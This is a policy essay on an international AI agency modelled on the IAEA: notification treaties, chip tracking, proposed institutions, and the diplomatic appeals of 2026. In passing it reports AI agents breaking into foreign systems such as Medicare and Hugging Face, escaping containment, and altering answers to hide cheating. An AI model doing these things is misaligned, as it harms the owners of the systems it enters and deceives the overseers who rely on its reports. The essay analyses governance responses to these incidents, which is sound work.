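A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish scientists used wind patterns to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

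IAEA member states negotiated two treaties in the summer of 1986 and adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One requires states to give notice of nuclear accidents, and the other covers emergency help. The notification treaty took effect on 27 October, according to the IAEA. It has 136 parties, including WHO and three other international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

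Several things made this speed possible. The Soviet government supported the treaties. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave negotiators a starting point. The notification treaty needed only three states to enter into force. Above all, neither treaty required governments to admit inspectors or limit their nuclear programmes, and governments had to act only if something went wrong.

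The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, covers accidents at facilities run by a government or by companies under its jurisdiction, if the danger has crossed a border or could do so. The home state must tell the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and must also tell the IAEA, which informs everyone else. The home state must then promptly provide further details and, as far as is reasonably practicable, quickly answer affected countries' questions.

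*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites this convention alongside the rules for aviation accidents and disease outbreaks. Most of its provisions would translate easily:

| The 1986 notification convention | What an AI version could require |
|---|---|
| Covers state facilities and private companies | Covers government agencies and private developers |
| Applies if radiation has crossed or may cross a border | Applies if an agent has entered or may enter a foreign system |
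| Home state notifies affected states and the IAEA at once | Home state notifies affected states and a central office at once |
| Report gives time, place, likely cause, expected development and protective measures | Report gives time, systems entered, passwords obtained, likely cause and whether the agent has stopped |
| Contact points available at all hours | Contact points available at all hours |

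If the United States and Australia had belonged to such a treaty in 2026, the United States would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare break-in, but it would also have needed a national law requiring OpenAI to report the break-in to the government first. Negotiators would have to decide which state counts as the home state when a company in one country runs its agent on servers in another.

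Outsiders can detect radiation more easily than a software incident. Sweden learned of Chernobyl from its own instruments, but Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI's email. An AI convention would therefore depend more heavily than a nuclear one on the developer's honesty and on how closely the developer watches its agents.

The nuclear convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. A team of European scientists later concluded that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied an accident, and no state filed a notification. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

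The second treaty, on assistance, lets a state ask for help from other members or through the IAEA. The others must promptly say whether they can help, but they do not have to provide it. After scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, killing four people, Brazil turned to the IAEA, and foreign doctors and radiation specialists came. A poorer country that found an AI agent in a ministry's servers would need a list of specialists willing to travel.

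An AI incident forum would have more in common with these two conventions than with the inspectorate. The victim of an AI agent needs to know whose agent it is, what it took and how to shut it out, and none of this requires counting computer chips. But an AI version of the conventions would not stop a company from running unsafe tests, just as the originals would not have prevented Chernobyl. People who want to prevent a catastrophe, not just hear about it quickly, therefore look to safeguards.

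### Can inspectors count chips as they count uranium?

Nuclear safeguards work because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, hard to make and detectable in tiny amounts. A finished AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, but Belfield argues that the process that produces it can't be copied this way, because it needs very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Most proposals would therefore track specialised chips.

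New chips would be relatively easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors at a few factories could track every new chip to a registered data centre.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of them, but had traced only 15 per cent to specific buildings. It searched only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. But satellites can reliably detect only data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

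The amount of computing inspectors would need to find is also shrinking. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in four years, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail. The IAEA had the same problem finding hidden activity in Iraq, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has stayed about the same since 1968.

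Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Laboratories can measure how far a sample of uranium is enriched, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as reliable meters on chips and mathematical proof of what a company has trained. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assess only technical feasibility, are more optimistic because inspectors could combine cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work, and could switch off any chips that still worried them. But a government would be reluctant to let foreigners switch off a data centre on a suspicion they could not prove.

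### Who would accept inspection, and why

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that accepted inspectors got civilian nuclear technology, which they wanted. The countries that already had nuclear weapons gave up little and avoided compulsory inspection.

An AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries, the United States and China, which already have the technology and so would not join to gain access to it. Poorer countries would welcome access, but most of them have little to inspect. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to advanced AI or computing power conditional on taking part, which might persuade governments without leading developers. For Washington and Beijing, the main benefit would have to be assurance about each other. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a new "Grand Bargain", in which the two governments would start negotiating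 at once and set up a first version of an International AI Agency by 2028.

Accascina hopes that companies will want inspection because a certificate from a multilateral body would reassure customers and governments worldwide. A company might value such a certificate, but it would probably not open its training records to get one.

The IAEA's safeguards cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. There are far fewer frontier developers, so the number of places to inspect is not a serious obstacle. But a developer can rent computers in many countries, and running an agent takes much less computing power than training its model. Inspectors could therefore account for every large training run without knowing that an agent had strayed from its assigned task.

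Critics also point out that governments built the nuclear industry, whereas private companies lead in AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the head of an AI company can release a model that harms millions of people when others later misuse it. She finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person.

Private ownership need not prevent inspection. The IAEA inspects privately owned power stations in Japan, for example, because the Japanese government has promised access and has laws to secure it. Trade secrets are a bigger difference between nuclear and AI inspection. A power company loses little if an inspector counts its fuel rods, but an AI developer might have to reveal its training methods.

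### Measuring what a model can do

An inspector who finds that eight kilograms of plutonium are missing does not have to argue about whether that is dangerous. AI has no equivalent quantity. A test can show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but a test that finds no such ability does not prove the model lacks it, since the testers may have prompted it poorly. Loss of control also depends on how a model tends to behave when nobody is watching, which is harder to test than what it can do.

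Regulators use the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute for measuring an AI model's dangerous abilities, as the EU's AI Act does. But nobody knows how much computation would produce particularly dangerous abilities, as a 2025 proposal for a strict treaty acknowledges.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that an IAEA for AI would copy the institution without the physical evidence that makes its findings credible, unless its designers solve this problem. This is a strong objection to an AI inspectorate, at least for now. It hardly affects a duty to report incidents, because server logs can show that an agent broke in even if no one had measured its abilities beforehand.

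### The main designs

Ho and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as several universities, set out four possible institutions in 2023:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring scientists together to agree on the risks and opportunities.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps check that they do.
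- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the models and computing power they need to study how to make AI safer.

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the first job. The Governance Organization is closest to the IAEA, but how intrusive it should be is left open. States could report on themselves, the organisation could review their laws, or inspectors could visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on. They also expect standards to lag behind the technology, and suggest that the few countries with frontier developers might have to act first.

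Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organisation the same year. It would certify countries, while their own regulators dealt with the companies, as Belfield explains. This would keep foreign inspectors away from company secrets. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, similarly audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Under Trager's plan, countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. The plan would depend on governments being willing to shut out American or Chinese AI if either country failed certification, which few economies could easily do.

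The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes would look directly at companies and their computing clusters and might carry out inspections. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*, only countries with adequate domestic regulation could have the most powerful chips. The United States already restricts chip exports, so part of this system exists, but a treaty would give other countries a say in the rules.

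Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would:

- put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which other powerful states could join;
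- prohibit training runs above 10^24 calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites;
- restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier;
- enforce these rules with export controls and sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting forbidden projects.

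The proposed limits would be strict. DeepSeek's 2025 R1 model took about four times the amount of training at which the draft's ban would begin. The smallest sites that satellites can reliably find hold some 600 times the permitted number of chips, so enforcement would rest mostly on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their plan does not exist, and that it would give up the American lead and could leak secrets. They think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks.

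The MIRI draft resembles the Baruch Plan more than the IAEA because it would restrict the leading powers first. It would also let people keep using existing models, so an agent built on one of them could still hack into a foreign ministry.

Others propose moving the most dangerous research into one secure international facility and prohibiting it elsewhere. The Lawfare article *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* points out that this would also need a system to detect secret projects. Baruch's proposed authority would have needed one too.

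Researchers in 2026 have focused on whether such plans could be enforced. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses and considers which could work for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals and find that they pay most attention to chips already under supervision, and less to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. The proposals are therefore most developed for the kind of monitoring that the IAEA already did competently before 1991.

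The most modest design of 2026 is Accascina's small UN testing unit. He would create it through the UN's current reform programme, using existing resources, including the UN's International Computing Centre.

### The critics and the replies

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, summarised by Digi24, argues that people who recommend the nuclear model misremember its history. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland dropped their plans largely because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway. On this account, inspections explain only part of the model's success, and the world has avoided nuclear war thanks in good part to luck.

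This history is fair, but it does not make inspectors useless. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them now. Governments that put pressure on a suspected cheat need evidence that others will believe, and the IAEA has often supplied it. Belfield rejects the claim that the IAEA has already failed, and says that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and catching violations. The more useful lesson from this history is that an AI agency would also need powerful states behind it.

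The same essay says that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political will. The incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026 caused no large-scale damage and seem remote from most people's lives, so the essay expects them to create too little lasting pressure for an oversight system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic debate, lists the lack of agreement on AI's risks among the common objections.

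The dates weaken this argument. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, which failed within a year, and the IAEA's statute took effect almost twelve years after the bombing. Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months. A shock seems to lead to an agreement fastest when the agreement requires little of governments and a draft already exists. Governments could draft an AI notification treaty before a disaster, and the OECD's common reporting framework already provides some of the material.

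AI Frontiers argues that nuclear policy is a poor basis for governing AI because AI is a general-purpose technology. Nobody could inspect every use of it. Ho and colleagues would limit oversight to advanced systems that pose serious global risks, but they admit that this boundary is hard to draw because the most advanced models soon become outdated and widely available. A rule requiring notification of cross-border harm, whatever model caused it, avoids much of this difficulty.

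LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. An international duty to report would depend on national laws, but a national law alone could leave a foreign victim uninformed, as the EU's rules would. Governments could write the national laws and the international duty at the same time.

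### The five tasks

The IAEA can receive notice of a nuclear emergency at any hour. Its staff then contact the government concerned, check what it has reported and pass the information on. An AI office could do the same with a small staff, but it would need engineers who could tell a serious break-in from a routine one.

The agency arranges help mainly by matching requests with specialists and equipment that governments have registered in advance. It also sends its own staff, and has kept experts at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant since September 2022. Their reports are often the only independent account of conditions there.

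The IAEA's safeguards inspectors have a right of access under agreements that states have signed in advance. After an accident, however, the agency's experts come only if the government invites them, and the 1986 conventions did not change this. An AI agency that copied the conventions exactly would have to rely on invitations, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. A better treaty would give it a right to examine the relevant logs after a serious incident.

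The Board can declare that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but the agency avoids deciding who carried out an attack. It has reported drone strikes at Zaporizhzhia without saying which side launched them, partly because its staff need both governments to let them work. An AI office would also have to choose whether to take a side if a government claimed that an intrusion was an accident and the victim did not believe it.

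To compel a state to respond, the IAEA can end its technical cooperation with that state or suspend its membership rights, but this matters little to a country prepared to do without them. Stronger measures require action by the Security Council. An AI agency could instead ask its members to close their markets to a company that hid an incident, if enough of them agreed to this in the treaty.

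## Calls for an international AI agency and the opposition to them

By late November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had endorsed an appeal for governments to explore creating an international AI institution. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave that figure ahead of a summit in Barbados, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States opposes global rules for AI, while China wants the UN to make them. Support for an "IAEA for AI" began three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the 2026 incidents cannot have been the original reason for it.

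### Calls before the incidents

Sam Altman told a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for worldwide AI standards. Six days later he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the world would probably need a similar agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their proposed authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of models. They wanted it to deal with threats to humanity's survival and let individual countries decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

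António Guterres said on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only UN members could create one. He repeated his support for a new UN body in July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. Lederer's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the same meeting that the world could not trust a handful of big companies to guarantee the safety of their systems. Arab News reports that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

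Governments agreed to much less than Altman and Guterres had suggested. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, promised to identify the risks of frontier AI and build a shared scientific understanding of them (Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*). Their declaration covers deliberate misuse and problems of control, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, but it did not create a new body. In September 2024, Guterres's advisory group decided not to recommend an international agency yet. It thought a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated.

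In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state, called for an international agreement on things AI should never do, such as copying itself (The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*). In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* suggested that governments use the new UN dialogue to produce a "roadmap", with a common framework for testing frontier models as its first annex. The guidance's main criticism was that AI governance is fragmented.

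A month later, panel speakers at a global AI summit in Delhi proposed transparent incident reporting and an international centre for responding to incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Both ideas predate the attack on Hugging Face. Eighty-six countries signed the summit's final statement, which offered only voluntary measures. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that the United States signed the statement, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

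### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal at the UN in New York. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which contains the full text, the leaders make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, test their models before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
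- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

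Under the third demand, the institution would convene states in response to a model's capabilities rather than its actions. The Medicare break-in might not have led to a meeting, since an agent can misuse a weak website without any new ability. The second demand covers incident reports and does not mention a new institution, so a government could endorse the whole text while intending to share reports through existing channels.

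Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries joined at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Anthony Albanese signed for Australia two days after his office heard about the Medicare break-in and two days before he told the public. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the text sets no thresholds and does not itself create an agency. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* also lists Italy and Poland as notable absentees.

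In a Politico interview relayed by DCNews, Stubb said his "personal preference" was a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to leave the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN would run it. Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA, according to A News, but hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject because they are smaller and more focused than the UN. The two sponsors were evidently designing the proposal around Donald Trump's dislike of the UN.

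Guterres welcomed the call the same day and repeated its request that UN members explore an institution (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). Five days earlier, he had told reporters that countries could best deal with AI's global risks by adopting shared principles and commitments (dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026)).

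### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council had discussed AI before, but its meeting on 23 September was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's presidency, had to explain why the subject belonged there. According to NYU CIC, France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. It thus justified the meeting partly by pointing to misuse, which fits the Council's usual work better than loss of control does.

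Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment and changed their answers to hide cheating. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He called for licences for frontier AI. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

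Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new threats. This is narrower than his 2023 proposal. An inspectorate would restrict OpenAI far more than a reporting system would, so the change suits the company, but it also addresses gaps exposed by the summer's incidents. Dario Amodei also asked for incident reporting, alongside his proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons.

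The ministers disagreed about who should act. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to his country's G20 presidency in 2027 and to work towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Russia's delegate said each state should decide at home how to keep AI under human control, and that any international dialogue should work by consensus. A consensus rule would let Russia block an agency.

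The IPS Journal commentary, whose writer was the OECD's envoy to the G20, criticises the choice of speakers. All the invited experts except Bengio ran AI companies, and nobody except the Council's own members spoke for poorer countries or campaign groups. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described.

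### From a scientists' letter to the Paris Call

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published the most specific request for a new body. The body would set standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of serious security incidents that they thought should eventually be public. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that they wanted developers to cut new frontier models off from outside networks at first. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. In September six American companies had signed an unenforceable accord at the White House.

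President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 participants on 9 November, in person in Paris and by video. They included leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The result was the Paris Call for AI Security, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in most detail. Its signatories agreed to:

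- develop a common way to evaluate models for misuse, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear threats, and for loss of control;
- publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public collection;
- strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

Developers also promised to let qualified outsiders test their models and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. That would help answer the question the Medicare case left open, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

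NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron as saying he had obtained commitments "from everyone". Only six states signed at first (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The United States, Britain and Japan took part but were not among the six. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but said countries could oversee models in different ways. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders, and argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to sell in signatories' markets (dpa-AFX). This requirement would put more pressure on developers than any other idea in these appeals, and governments could impose it through their own laws without an agency.

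### Bridgetown, the G7 and the G20

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. There, Guterres proposed a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that it would combine safety tests, standards and transparency rules with independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. Gill said the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation.

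Guterres also said he did not want to impose a single model on every country. He wanted the summit to make national approaches compatible through comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from incidents (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). This is very different from the agency he favoured in 2023, and easier for governments to accept.

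Small states at Bridgetown made more practical requests. Mottley wanted an AI company to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and wanted the right to switch off any system her government buys. Gill cited a World Bank finding that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. An agency that sent warnings to a country without such a team would accomplish little unless it also sent people.

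Berliner Zeitung found no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to the proposal. The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and HeadTopics reported that Chinese experts were expected.

The G7 discussed sharing information about AI incidents at its summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The public did not yet know about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Neither the G7 nor the G20 appears to have proposed an agency by early December. The United States hosts the G20 until the end of 2026, so Britain's presidency in 2027 is the better opportunity to propose one. The G20 has moved fast before. In April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, its leaders turned an existing forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board. This required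 no treaty, but the American government supported it.

### The American objection

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Arab News reports that he objects partly because he does not want to slow a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution, and partly because he wants to preserve the American lead over China. He repeated the objection at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, while accepting that AI has harmful elements that need careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

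Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should instead build their own expertise and institutions, and cooperate by sharing good practice (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). He said international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand.

Kratsios is right that few governments can currently judge a developer's evidence, and an inspectorate without competent staff might approve unsafe models. But that is a reason to have an office that collects incident reports, because officials would learn from the work. The IPS Journal commentary answers him similarly, proposing an independent technical body modelled on the OECD's anti-bribery work, in which members approve reports on one another's conduct and no single country can block a report.

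Kratsios rejected global governance in February, before the incidents, and they have not visibly softened the American position. But the United States has accepted several arrangements that restrict it very little. It agreed to the incident channel with China, signed the voluntary statement in Delhi and sent Bessent to Macron's meeting. It seems to object to bodies that could constrain American companies, but it might tolerate an exchange of warnings.

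Some of the industry agrees with Trump. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slower pace, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

### The European and Chinese positions

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks of rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, her superior, von der Leyen, had signed the call to explore a new institution. The two positions are compatible if Virkkunen meant only that the EU needs no further law of its own, but officials who think their own rules are adequate have less reason to push for a global body.

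Her view is hard to defend for the Medicare break-in, which the AI Act may not cover because OpenAI was using the agent internally. It would be more convincing if a model on sale in Europe had harmed Europeans.

China has not objected to international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. President Xi Jinping had called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, had earlier proposed a safety framework centred on the UN. However, China was not among the first signatories of either the Finnish-Norwegian text or the Paris text.

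China has reasons to prefer the UN. Every member has a vote in the General Assembly, where many developing countries often side with China, while a club led by European governments would probably write rules without it. China also has a second forum in its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which it can shape directly. This doesn't mean China would admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories. As long as the United States rejects an agency, China can support one in general terms without having to decide whether to accept inspections.

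### Did the missing forum cause the calls?

If governments wanted an agency mainly because loss-of-control incidents had no international forum, then after July 2026 they should have complained about that gap and said less than before about biological and cyber misuse, for which other bodies exist.

| Appeal | Reasons given | New body? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues, May 2023 | Future superintelligence | Yes, with inspectors |
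| Guterres, mid-2023 | Misuse, malfunction, links with nuclear and biological technology | Yes, if governments agree |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | No |
| Center on International Cooperation, January 2026 | Fragmented governance | No, a roadmap |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | AI systems evading safeguards and entering real systems; expert warnings | Explore one |
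| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Failures to contain models that can hack | Yes, for standards and incident records |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Study a mechanism |
| Guterres at Bridgetown, November 2026 | Fragmented protections, cyberattacks, unexpected behaviour | No, a framework |

Since July 2026, people calling for an international AI agency have been able to cite actual incidents, where earlier they could only warn about what AI might do. The Finnish-Norwegian text refers to systems that got around test safeguards and into real networks, and Stubb and Støre cited the Hugging Face attack when they launched the text. Heads of government now lead the campaign, whereas in 2023 the main advocates were a company executive and a UN official.

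The lack of a forum is a much less prominent argument. The Finnish-Norwegian signatories do not complain that nobody was responsible for the summer's incidents, and they ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms. In Bridgetown, Guterres complained of fragmentation, but the Center on International Cooperation made the same complaint in January. The IPS Journal commentary comes closest to the argument, because it begins with the question of who is in charge if something goes wrong with AI, which its writer first asked several years ago.

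Misuse also remained a concern in the Paris Call, Amodei's speech and France's reasons for convening the Security Council. The Finnish-Norwegian text does not mention biological weapons, but DCNews's account of the launch lists them among the main dangers, along with cyberattacks and killer robots. When people used AI tools to attack the Canadian and British governments that autumn, the British prime minister also responded by seeking international safeguards, although several forums already deal with cyberattacks.

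The calls had other causes too. Støre said he and Stubb acted because AI companies had expressed concern. The General Assembly's annual gathering gave them a date and an audience, and in the weeks before it a former Anthropic researcher had warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The incidents and the companies' warnings therefore probably led to the calls, while the lack of a forum probably influenced what people asked for. The demand for shared incident reports was peripheral in the 2023 texts but appears in nearly every major appeal after July 2026.

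Australia is the strongest case for a direct link, because Albanese signed the call within days of hearing about the Medicare break-in. But he may already have decided to sign, and his main response was a plan for national law.

### What earlier shocks produced

Advocates of an agency often argue that governments act quickly when they are frightened. The evidence from five well-known shocks is mixed. The table shows the time from the first public signs of trouble to the agreement.

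| Shock | What governments agreed | Time | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, 1973 | International Energy Agency | 13 months | The OECD and its oil committee |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on notification and assistance | 5 months | The IAEA and its voluntary guidelines |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No inspectorate; an informal network of health ministries | 1 month for the network | A draft inspection treaty that Washington had rejected |
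| SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 27 months | WHO and a revision begun in 1995 |
| Attacks on Estonia, 2007 | A NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn | 12 months | NATO and an earlier Estonian proposal |

In each of the four clear successes, governments extended an existing organisation, and in most cases they had a proposal ready. Estonia suggested the cyber centre in 2004, three years before the attacks, and seven countries founded it in May 2008. A shock seems to speed up existing work more reliably than it starts something new.

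The anthrax letters did not change the US position on inspections, but in November 2001 the health ministers of the G7 countries and Mexico, with the European Commission, set up the Global Health Security Initiative to coordinate their preparations for biological attacks. The initiative, which required no treaty and carried out no inspections, still exists.

The size of the task also affected how long the response took. The Chernobyl treaties covered accident notification and assistance, and the Tallinn centre does research and training but not attack response. The duties adopted after SARS were the broadest and took the longest to agree. None of the five shocks led to an inspectorate.

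Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and people tend to remember the shocks that led to change. For example, no new international body followed the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017.

### How the International Energy Agency began

The International Energy Agency is worth examining because governments created it as a new organisation, and because the countries that caused the oil crisis behind it never joined. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, and importing countries were competing for the remaining oil.

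Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed in December 1973 that oil-importing countries work together, and in February 1974 the United States brought 13 governments to Washington. France feared a confrontation with the producers and too much American influence, so it refused to take part in the follow-up, and the others continued without it. In November 1974 the OECD created the International Energy Agency as an autonomous body within its own structure, and 16 countries signed the agreement that set out the agency's work.

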